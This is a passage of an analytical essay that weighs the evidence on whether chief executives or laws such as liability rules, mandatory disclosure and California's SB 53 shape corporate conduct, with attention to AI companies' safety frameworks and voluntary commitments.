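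Most estimates attribute between 10% and 20% of the variation in American companies' profits to the CEO (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014, *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*). In 2014 Markus Fitza argued that most of this effect is due to chance. When Fitza replaced the real profits with random numbers, the usual analysis still produced a CEO effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for the real data. Fitza concluded that only 4 or 5 percentage points could clearly be attributed to leadership.

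Random numbers produce a CEO effect because each chief executive's average can adjust to fit noise. Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 20,348 annual results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Once the company averages are included, the chief executives add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 further averages. Each one will fit about 1/20,348 of the variation in pure noise by chance, so together they should "explain" about 11% of it. The figure in Quigley and Graffin's random data was 11.0%.

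The adjusted R² is a standard correction for the fit a model gains just from having more variables. It cuts the CEO effect to zero in the random data, but only from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data. Quigley and Graffin prefer a multilevel model, which accounts for the grouping of chief executives within companies and companies within industries. That model put the CEO effect at 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data. Quigley and Graffin were right that Fitza had subtracted too much.

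Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. Random numbers drawn anew each year largely average out over a chief executive's tenure, but real luck can last. Quigley and Graffin mention Mary Barra, who took over General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches caused by decisions made years earlier. They argue that such events hide as many exceptional leaders as they make others falsely appear exceptional, so the errors should cancel out.

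But the errors don't cancel. Suppose two chief executives raise profits by 2 points and two others lower them by 2. In each pair, lasting luck adds 1 point to one executive's result and subtracts 1 from the other's, so the four results are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Luck has made two of them look more exceptional and two less, as Quigley and Graffin expect. Without luck, the squares of the results would add up to 16. With luck they add up to 20, and the extra 4 is counted as part of the CEO effect. Lasting luck therefore inflates the estimated CEO effect on profits, though nobody knows by how much.

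### Conduct that goes beyond the law

Luck is less of a problem for policy conduct, because a company decides for itself whether to oppose a bill or publish a test result. Corporate social responsibility is the closest outcome to policy conduct for which there is a good estimate of executives' influence. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) defines it as voluntary policies and actions that go beyond legal obligations and benefit people other than the owners.

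Wernicke and colleagues mainly used data from KLD, an investment firm that rated American companies on community relations, diversity, employees, the environment, human rights and products. KLD listed each company's strengths and concerns, and a company's score was the number of strengths minus the number of concerns. The sample covers 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies from 1993 to 2015. The researchers repeated the analysis with a smaller set of ratings from a second provider, Asset4.

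| Share of variation in social responsibility | KLD | Asset4 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Industry | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| Company, before the chief executive took over | 33.8% | 42.7% |
| Chief executive | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Unexplained | 28.4% | 11.9% |

In both datasets, the company's condition at the handover explains more than the chief executive does. Still, the 30% estimate is about twice the usual one for profits, partly because of the "CEO in context" method, which Hambrick and Quigley invented.

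Older methods compare a company's score under one chief executive with its average over the whole period. Suppose a company scores 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. The average is 9, so the second chief executive gets credit for only 1 point. Hambrick and Quigley object that this average includes the second chief executive's own score and that of a successor who had not yet arrived. Their method compares the second chief executive's score with the first's, which gives the second credit for 5 points. It also replaces the industry's long-run average with the average of the other companies in the industry in the same year. They changed the method partly because the old one ranked Louis Gerstner, widely credited with saving IBM, as a poor chief executive.

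For social responsibility, the inherited conditions were the company's score, profitability and spare resources over the two years before the new leader started. Wernicke and colleagues also ran the older methods on KLD's ratings, though the samples differ somewhat because the methods need different data.

| Method | CEO effect |
|---|---|
| CEO in context | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | 22.3% |
| Managers who moved, plus other chief executives of the same companies | 15.3% |
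| Averages entered in sequence, chief executive last | 12.7% |
| Only managers who moved (Bertrand and Schoar's method) | 6.8% |

The new method improves on the old comparison but still overstates chief executives' influence. If a company's score rises because a new investor insists on it, or because the company has just lost a lawsuit, the method attributes the rise to whoever was in charge, unless the rest of the industry improved too. A comparison of rules and leaders should separate structural incentives like these from the chief executive's own effect. At the other extreme, Bertrand and Schoar's method counts only what a manager does consistently at two companies, and just 48 chief executives in this sample had run two. The chief executive's share plausibly lies between 7% and 30%.

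The high estimate does not seem to depend on the number of terms in the model. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, applied the method to the profits of a much larger set of companies. Correcting for the fit a model gains just from having more terms markedly reduced the CEO effect, but it still accounted for about a third of the variation. Wernicke and colleagues had already made that correction.

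The CEO effect might also reflect boards deciding on a new course before choosing a leader. One test of this looked only at the 359 successions that followed a death, a health problem or a natural retirement. The CEO effect in this group was 26.9%, close to the figure for the full sample. This only partly addresses the concern, because the board still picked the new chief executive and could have picked someone to change the company's direction.

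The study cannot show that leaders matter more than law, because its outcome, social responsibility, is defined as conduct beyond what the law requires. Wernicke and colleagues also left out highly regulated industries such as finance. A strict law could change every company's behaviour without appearing in their 30% figure. California now requires safety frameworks, for example, so an AI company's framework would count as social responsibility only where it goes beyond the legal minimum.

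Wernicke and colleagues expect chief executives to matter less under heavy regulation, and their data modestly support this. The CEO effect was 32.7% in industries that give managers more freedom and 27.0% in those that give them less, and the gap between companies with plentiful and scarce resources was similar. International comparisons suggest that national institutions can make a bigger difference. Hambrick and Quigley cite earlier research in which Japanese chief executives had very little effect on their companies' performance.

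Leaders also appear to have somewhat more influence over companies' good works ("strengths") than over the harm they do ("concerns"). The chief executive accounted for 26.5% of the variation in strengths and 21.2% in concerns. The year and the industry together accounted for 3.9% of the variation in strengths, but 22.8% in concerns. If AI companies are similar, replacing a chief executive would change how much voluntary safety research a company publishes more than how often its products cause harm.

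### Lobbying

Wernicke and colleagues named lobbying and voluntary disclosure among the outcomes for which researchers should estimate a CEO effect next. Existing studies of lobbying mostly test whether particular kinds of chief executive lobby differently, which can show that leaders matter but not how much they matter in total. It has been hard to measure how much any factor influences companies' politics. *CEO Personality and Ideological Corporate Political Activity* describes earlier results as "anemic" because they generally explained only 2–4% of the variation.

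Bruce Rudy and Andrew Johnson examined 100 large American companies over 27 years. In *The Chief Political Officer*, they report that a chief executive's age, time in the job, education and career background predict whether and how the company invests in politics. According to Carver (2016), younger and newer chief executives, and those with backgrounds in law or finance, were more likely to build a lobbying team inside the company. Older and longer-serving ones tended to hire outside lobbyists, who are often former politicians with good connections. Rudy thinks outside lobbyists are better at protecting existing arrangements, while a skilled internal team may be able to change policy over time.

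A link between leaders' legal backgrounds and company lobbying could be evidence of leaders' influence, but a company that expects years of political trouble might both create a lobbying department and appoint a lawyer as chief executive. The lawyer's background would then predict the lobbying without causing it.

Unsal and colleagues (2016), in *Corporate Lobbying, CEO Political Ideology and Firm Performance*, classified chief executives by their campaign donations. Companies with Republican-leaning chief executives lobbied on more bills and spent more on lobbying. The extra lobbying did not seem to pay, since the costs offset the benefits and these companies had lower market values relative to their assets. Lobbying done in the company's interest should have earned something, so the result is consistent with some chief executives lobbying out of conviction. However, companies in political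 difficulty may also lobby heavily and still do badly.

A chief executive's politics may also affect how open a company is. *The Politics of CEOs*, which covers more than 3,800 chief executives from 2000 to 2017, finds that companies led by Republicans tend to tell investors less about their political spending. This is one of the few results that connect a leader's views to both halves of policy conduct, because it concerns disclosure about political activity.

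In the largest of these lobbying studies, Scott Kuban and colleagues (2022) also looked at which party was in power. They followed more than 4,100 listed companies from 1998 to 2018, according to Freeman News' *Research shows CEO political ideology alignment influences lobbying strategy*. Control of the House of Representatives changed three times in that period, so a chief executive could face a friendly government and then a hostile one. Companies spent less on lobbying when the chief executive's politics differed from the governing party's, and the wider the difference, the less they spent. They also relied less on their own lobbyists and more on outside firms. Kuban's explanation is that most chief executives support one party, and their contacts are less useful when that party loses power.

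Every company has to deal with whoever is in government, but how that affects its lobbying depends on who runs the company. A single percentage for leaders' influence would miss this, because a conservative and a liberal chief executive might lobby equally hard on average but in different years.

The effect was weaker in heavily regulated industries such as energy, car manufacturing and finance, where companies build relationships with both parties whoever is in charge. Travis and Ridge (2022), in *The Executive as Outlier*, add that dependence on government contracts weakens it. These findings complicate the prediction that leaders will keep their influence over lobbying as disclosure laws tighten, because such laws give a company more reason to stay on good terms with every government. If AI companies follow the same pattern, heavier regulation and larger government contracts should make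 their lobbying budgets depend less on their leaders' politics.

Budgets show how much a company lobbies but not which side it takes, so a company that spends $5 million supporting a safety bill looks the same in these data as one that spends $5 million fighting it. Researchers also see little of what leaders do personally. Nownes, in *Political Activities of American Corporate Leaders*, finds that leaders do much of their advocacy in private and mostly avoid public activities such as testifying to Congress. Politically active companies have politically active leaders, and Nownes concludes that the leaders' activity mainly serves the company's interests. This seems to conflict with the finding that Republican leaders' extra lobbying doesn't pay, though both could be true if executives mean to help their companies but misjudge what will help.

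### Would founders of AI companies matter more?

Nearly all this evidence comes from listed companies, most of them large, and the main methods exclude founding chief executives, who still run several of the AI companies. Bertrand and Schoar needed managers who had held senior posts at two companies. Wernicke and colleagues needed each chief executive to have a predecessor, so they could measure what the new one had inherited. Such samples could include Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but not Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have led their companies since they were founded.

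The studies of deaths suggest that founders matter more than other chief executives. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 5.9% after the sudden death of a founder younger than 59 and rose by 7.0% after that of a founder older than 65. The gap was smaller for chief executives in general. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership. Companies in the smallest third lost 6.7% on average, while those in the largest third gained 1.6%. The paper also cites studies of Norwegian and American start-ups in which an entrepreneur's death seriously harmed the company's survival and growth.

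Some features of AI companies suggest that their leaders have less influence. Keller and colleagues found smaller CEO effects at larger companies and among chief executives with longer tenures, and the leading AI companies are no longer small. The tenure result may be partly statistical, since chance affects an average less when it covers more years. AI companies also depend on a few investors and suppliers, which should limit their leaders' freedom. On balance, a founder probably has more influence than the average chief executive in these studies, but the evidence for this concerns share prices and survival. A founder's death may ruin a start-up because nobody else understands the product, which is weak evidence about whether a different founder would have supported a different bill.

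Founders have another kind of influence that none of these methods can measure. They choose the first investors, help write the rules for appointing directors and hire the people who later run the policy team. Those arrangements can continue to constrain successors after the founder leaves. If a successor keeps the company's policies because the founder's investors and directors insist on it, a study of the succession will find that the change of leader made no difference.

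## Have liability, disclosure and regulation changed companies' conduct in other industries?

Researchers can study rules more easily than leaders, because a court ruling or a new law often affects some companies but not similar ones, more or less by accident. Economists compare how the two groups change, a method called difference-in-differences. If pollution rises by 7% at the factories a ruling affects and by 2% at the others, they attribute the extra 5 percentage points to the ruling. That is correct only if pollution would have risen equally in both groups without the ruling.

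The best of these studies measure pollution, injuries and patents, not lobbying or positions on bills. So they are better evidence about whether rules make companies safer or more open than about whether rules change what companies tell legislators.

### Liability and toxic waste

When a factory contaminates the ground, the US Superfund law can make those responsible pay for the cleanup, even years after the site has closed. The average cleanup costs $43 million, which can bankrupt a small subsidiary. Whether its parent company had to pay used to depend on where the factory stood. In some regions, federal appeals courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Courts elsewhere usually held the parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*.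 Parents with factories in the stricter regions then had less to lose from pollution, while little changed for parents elsewhere.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, followed the factories of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. After the ruling, toxic waste released into the ground rose by 5–9% in the formerly strict regions relative to the others. Factories without a parent company showed no such rise, which makes a regional boom or a change in local attitudes an unlikely explanation. Output and employment hardly changed, but factories made fewer improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. In an average year they reported such improvements for about 5% of the chemicals they used, and the ruling lowered that share by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

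Akey and Appel mainly compare factories that belonged to the same parent in the same year, and so usually answered to the same chief executive. A new chief executive who cared less about pollution would have affected factories in both kinds of region. This is the closest the research comes to a case where the rules and companies' conduct changed but the leaders did not. The comparison does not measure how much a different chief executive would have changed that conduct.

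The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, as expected, since a parent needs protection only when its subsidiary can't pay. Among listed companies, it came mainly from those whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. A successor on the same contract would have the same reason to take risks, so this kind of pay is a structural incentive even though it works through individuals. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the groups also differed in other ways.

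The size of the effect is much less certain than "5–9%" suggests. About 85% of the pollution records show no ground waste at all, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. This gives great weight to tiny amounts. Suppose one factory's waste rises from 0 to 10 pounds and another's falls from 20,000 to 10,000. Total pollution has nearly halved, but the first factory's logarithm rises by 2.4 and the second's falls by only 0.7, so the average logarithm rises.

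Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran the simplest version of Akey and Appel's analysis with a Poisson model, which can handle zeros without adding anything to them. The estimated effect changed from an increase of about 5% to a decrease of about 5%. But the new estimate is very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from roughly a 27% fall to a 25% rise, so it is consistent with both the original finding and no effect.

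*Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that a Poisson model can also perform badly when data contain many zeros and vary more in some places than in others. The problem with logarithms is widespread, too. *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications* (Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 46 papers that rely on similar methods and found that 14–37% of the key estimates gained or lost statistical significance after modest changes.

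This criticism does not apply to the drop in process improvements, because Akey and Appel recorded only whether a factory had made one. The drop is good evidence that parent companies spent less on prevention once they were less likely to pay for the damage. It is unclear how much more waste went into the ground as a result.

Companies may also structure themselves to avoid liability. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with many layers may be in dirtier businesses.

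### When liability drives suppliers away

Liability can also stop companies from doing useful things. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont supplied the plastics for many medical implants. Jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail, and the company went bankrupt in 1990. Many of its patients sued DuPont, which still had money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants accounted for little of these suppliers' revenue, so a growing number of them stopped selling to implant makers.

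*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants because their failures could have discouraged inventors. Implant patents still fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990, while patenting of plastics by their suppliers did not decline.

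Patients might have lost confidence in every kind of implant, which would have reduced patenting whatever the courts did. To check this, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign implant makers, who faced similar demand but could more easily buy plastics from foreign suppliers. The American companies' implant patents fell even relative to the foreign makers'. The study can't settle whether patients ended up worse off. It estimates that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but doesn't subtract the injuries they would have caused.

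In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The suppliers' withdrawal helped change the law, so liability affected government policy as well as the market.

More liability doesn't always mean less innovation. Galasso and Luo cite evidence that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research. In their own earlier work, they found fewer medical-device patents in states after those states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Lawsuits give companies a reason to invent safer designs. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo found that companies introduced fewer new products in the device categories where lawsuits occurred, even if nobody had sued them, but patenting did not slow.

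The implant case was unusual because a supplier of a general-purpose material became responsible for harms it could not predict, caused by small customers that could not pay. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a natural setting for the same problem. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on a large developer's model might go bankrupt after a serious error, and its patients would then have a strong reason to sue the developer. In Tsoy's model of the AI market, a provider that takes on its customers' liability raises its fees to match, but DuPont's experience suggests that a provider that can't estimate the risk may refuse to serve medical start-ups.

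### Publishing what was already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. It required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The government had posted the same records on its website since 2000, but few people visited it, and outsiders struggled to work out which company owned which mine.

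Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to publish safety records in their financial reports with 23,533 whose owners did not. Mines in the first group had 11% fewer safety citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries than expected from the comparison with the second. The safety gains came with lower productivity at coal mines in the first group, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

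A company also had to file a separate notice within four business days whenever an inspector found an imminent danger. Share prices fell by 0.41% on average after such a notice. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $41 million, or 41 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Part of the fall would have happened without the notice, because a dangerous mine may have to close. But investors reacted more strongly when a company filed a notice than when the same kind of danger appeared only on the government's website. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after a filing.

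Investors may not be the whole explanation. Senior managers have to certify the financial reports, so they now put their names to the safety record every quarter. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this could have drawn their attention to safety or embarrassed them. If so, the rule worked partly by changing what the existing leaders noticed, which Hambrick and Mason thought depended on a leader's background.

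Mine inspectors might have become more lenient once a citation meant bad publicity. Christensen and colleagues note that restaurant inspectors did something similar when hygiene grades became public, giving more scores just above the grade boundaries. But if mine inspectors had been downgrading serious violations, minor citations should have risen, and they did not. Injuries also fell, which suggests that safety really improved, although mine operators report injuries themselves.

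The disaster could also have improved safety without any new rule. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that in the second year after a mining disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fall by 18–80% and productivity by 11%. Such a response can explain the result only if companies that report to the SEC respond to disasters more than other mine owners do. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups responded alike after a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. This is evidence against that explanation, but it comes from only one earlier episode.

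Like the pollution study, this one estimates the average effect of a rule across many companies and does not compare it with the effect of leaders. Suppose the manager of one mine responds to the new rule by cutting citations by 22%, and the manager of another does nothing. The average cut is 11%, the same as if both had cut citations by 11%. But the choice of manager matters as much as the rule in the first case and not at all in the second.

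### Warnings that anyone could write

The SEC had less success with cybersecurity. Companies that report to it describe their main risks in their annual reports, and in October 2011 it issued guidance on how those reports should cover cyberattacks. According to Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, the hope behind this and later measures was that investors would move their money to more secure companies.

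Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, examined whether the warnings were informative. They found that the length of a cyber warning was informative. Its presence also helped to predict which companies would later report an incident, but this finding applies only to the years before the guidance. Once the regulator has asked for a warning, companies can publish the same paragraph whether they fear an attack or are only following their lawyers' advice.

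*SEC cybersecurity guidelines* (Morse, Raval and Wingender, 2017) examines what companies did after the SEC issued its cybersecurity guidance. A 2015 version of the paper reports that only a relatively small share changed their risk disclosures. Most disclosed no specific cyber risk. Both results make sense if companies with little they wanted to say either added standard wording or stayed silent.

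The SEC issued more guidance in 2018 and a binding rule in July 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023). The rule did not end the use of standard wording. CFO Dive reported on an analysis of 71 filings that disclosed breaches in the rule's first year, 52% of which gave "only boilerplate information" about how the company had responded. BreachRx, which produced the analysis, sells software for managing such incidents and so has an interest in finding fault.

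This evidence is weaker than the evidence from mining. The 2011 guidance applied to all SEC-reporting companies at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group, and cyberattacks were changing at the same time. Still, one difference between the two disclosure policies plausibly explains their results. Mine owners had to publish a government inspector's findings, even those they considered minor, while companies wrote their own cyber warnings and decided which risks to mention. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires look more like the cyber warnings, since the developer writes the text and chooses the policies in it.

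### Promises without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in 1989 because the public thought badly of the industry (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Supporters of such programmes expect members to improve because their peers are improving, much as DiMaggio and Powell would predict. Critics expect some members to benefit from the improved reputation without doing the work.

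King and Lenox tested these predictions on Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and largely agreed with the critics. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Because chemical companies chose whether to join, the study is not a natural experiment. Members may have differed from other companies from the start, since a company with a bad record has more to gain from joining.

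Lenox calls this problem adverse selection and describes two others. Members may make less effort after joining (moral hazard), and companies outside the programme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). All three could affect voluntary commitments on AI. A developer with weak safety practices gains more from signing a pledge than one the public already trusts, and an accident at any one company would damage the reputation of the others.

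People can also credit a programme with progress that would have happened without it. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had since replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

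Outside verification is one of the features King later found in successful programmes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes also rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. Self-regulation may therefore depend partly on regulation, since a voluntary programme may work because companies fear what legislators will do if it fails. By this standard, the framework promises that sixteen AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 were weak until legislators began to take them up. SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their frameworks, which is the kind of sanction Responsible Care lacked, though the penalty is small.

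### Which of these conditions do AI companies meet?

A single federal agency keeps records of citations and injuries at American mines, so outsiders can compare one mine with another. AI companies have no common measure of safety. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, which makes it hard to tell whether one company's report is better than another's. Some of the law's duties are easy to check, such as publishing a report by the day a model is released or justifying a change to the company's framework within 30 days. If the mining evidence is a guide, the law should improve conduct most where compliance is easy to check.

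The state could also count critical safety incidents, but its threshold for them is high, so a developer might go years without reporting any. Mine citations are more useful because they are frequent and come before the accidents they are meant to prevent.

Customers, investors, employees and journalists all watch AI companies, but it is less clear that they will punish bad news. A more dangerous mine is a worse investment, but a report that a new AI model can break into computer systems is also evidence that its developer is ahead. Rivals draw this inference in Ding's model, and investors could too. Publicity about a dangerous AI model might then raise its developer's value. California also keeps incident reports confidential, so investors can't react to them as they did to the danger notices from mines.

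Enforcement is the weakest of these conditions for AI companies, at least in the United States. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and in 2011 they imposed more than $152 million in fines. No American law requires inspectors to visit AI companies on such a schedule. The closest equivalent will be the annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028. Auditors may feel some of the same pressure as the restaurant inspectors, because companies must publish the audit reports. The European Union's larger fines make it a more credible enforcer, but its public sees only summaries of developers' documents, whereas American laws require companies to disclose more.

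By Shavell's reasoning, the threat of lawsuits should give the largest AI developers a real reason to prevent harms they can afford to pay for, such as a single death, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe. It should have little effect on start-ups, or on thinly funded subsidiaries that larger companies set up to run risky products. Among AI companies, these are the most similar to the subsidiaries struggling to pay their bills that produced most of the extra pollution in Akey and Appel's study.

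## Do AI companies publish more about safety when a law requires it?

A disclosure law can make an AI company publish a document that would not otherwise exist, change what the document promises, and make the company keep those promises. SB 53 appears to have led companies to publish new documents, but there is little sign so far that it has made their promises stronger or their revisions easier to follow. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept its promises.

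### What companies publish without a law

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen technology companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws, protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised.

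The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights (trained parameters), where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Those eleven may still guard their models, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details that could help thieves. Some signatories also do little model development of their own. The scores measure how openly companies account for their promises, and only indirectly whether they keep them.

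The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they might have published as much without any pledge. Still, a 70-point gap between companies that made the same promises is very wide, and the White House created no monitoring or penalty that might have narrowed it.

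Voluntary disclosure can also decline. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. One of those companies, xAI, got 14, and IBM got 95.

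The Seoul pledge of May 2024 was more successful, at least in getting companies to publish documents. Companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that have published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and South Korea's Naver and the start-up Magic followed within weeks. The other seven published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025. The public deadline seems to have prompted companies as different as Amazon, Microsoft and xAI to publish, even though it carried no penalty. xAI's document was only a draft, however, and at least four of the original sixteen signatories are missing from Zhu's list.

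The newest voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has not yet reached its first deadline. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory safety framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

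Because of the accord, these companies should already have auditors when Illinois's audit law takes effect in 2028, so it will be harder to tell whether the law changes their conduct. If they haven't begun publishing the audits by then, the law will still test whether a legal requirement leads them to publish.

### Six companies under one permissive law

AI companies sometimes find threats of violence in users' chats and report them to the police. American law allows this in an emergency but doesn't require it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 public documents from six companies to find out when each company says it may make such reports.

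| Company | Stated grounds for passing on a chat | Says that a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No |
| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and protecting property | No |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No |
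| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property or anyone's personal safety | No |

OpenAI says the most, but its row in the table depends on which document one reads. The narrow wording is from a safety notice, and a later privacy policy lets OpenAI share data with governments for broader reasons. None of the six companies says which facts would decide a case or whether it would tell the user afterwards. The three evaluators, all authors of the study, disagreed on 7 of their 48 judgments, so some of the finer distinctions are debatable.

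Cheon and colleagues reason that differences between companies under the same law reflect the companies' own choices. That seems right, but a company's choice doesn't have to come from its leader's outlook. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's safety notice also dates from 2026, so the shooting may explain the notice's detail better than anything about Sam Altman does.

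A company with a vague policy can still act. In September 2026 Anthropic contacted the authorities about a Florida woman who had told its chatbot, Claude, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun.

### New documents for a new law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the dates in Zhu's collection suggest that companies wrote documents with it in mind. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. In the latest version, it promises to justify any material update within 30 days, in almost the same words as the act. On 30 December xAI replaced its risk policy with a renamed framework. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which it says explains how its safety practices "align with specific regulatory requirements" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

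All three companies already had a framework, so they responded to the law by adding a second document or replacing the first. A company's first framework would be a clearer success for the law, but Zhu's collection contains none from 2026.

Companies resist more when publishing would harm their business. On 29 December 2025, the day before the date on its new safety framework, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Elon Musk ran xAI on both days, so a change of leader can't explain why the company fought one law and published a document under the other. The likelier reason is that xAI writes its own safety framework and can leave out whatever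 it likes, whereas its rivals would learn something from disclosures about its training data.

Some developers may decide to break such a law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that California's civil penalty for failing to disclose training data is at most $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure could expose the developer to much more serious copyright or privacy claims. A company that has used copyrighted books without permission could therefore lose far less money by paying the penalty than by disclosing that it used them.

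Companies have also disclosed more than the law requires. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an outside evaluator, examine their most capable internal models for a published report on risk. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation. It requires large developers to report quarterly on catastrophic risks from using models internally, but those reports are confidential, so the public may have learned more about this subject from the voluntary evaluation.

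### How much do the frameworks promise?

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

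Nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods, so low scores for a new industry are not very surprising. But the typical company could triple its score, to 54%, by matching the best commitment its peers have already made on each criterion.

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The median score there is 20%, but a company that adopted the best existing practices would score 75%. At least half the companies scored zero on having a dedicated executive for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most companies hedge their commitments to major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

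SB 53's fines can't have caused this vagueness, because nearly all of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored date from before the act became law. Complying with the act wouldn't raise most of the scores either, because a company can cover all ten required subjects without setting a measurable limit on any of them. The study also scores what companies say they will do, so a company with a poor document may still have careful staff.

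### Changes that readers are not told about

Nobody has yet repeated that scoring on frameworks written under SB 53. The best available evidence on whether the law changed their content is Zhu's comparison of successive versions of the same companies' frameworks.

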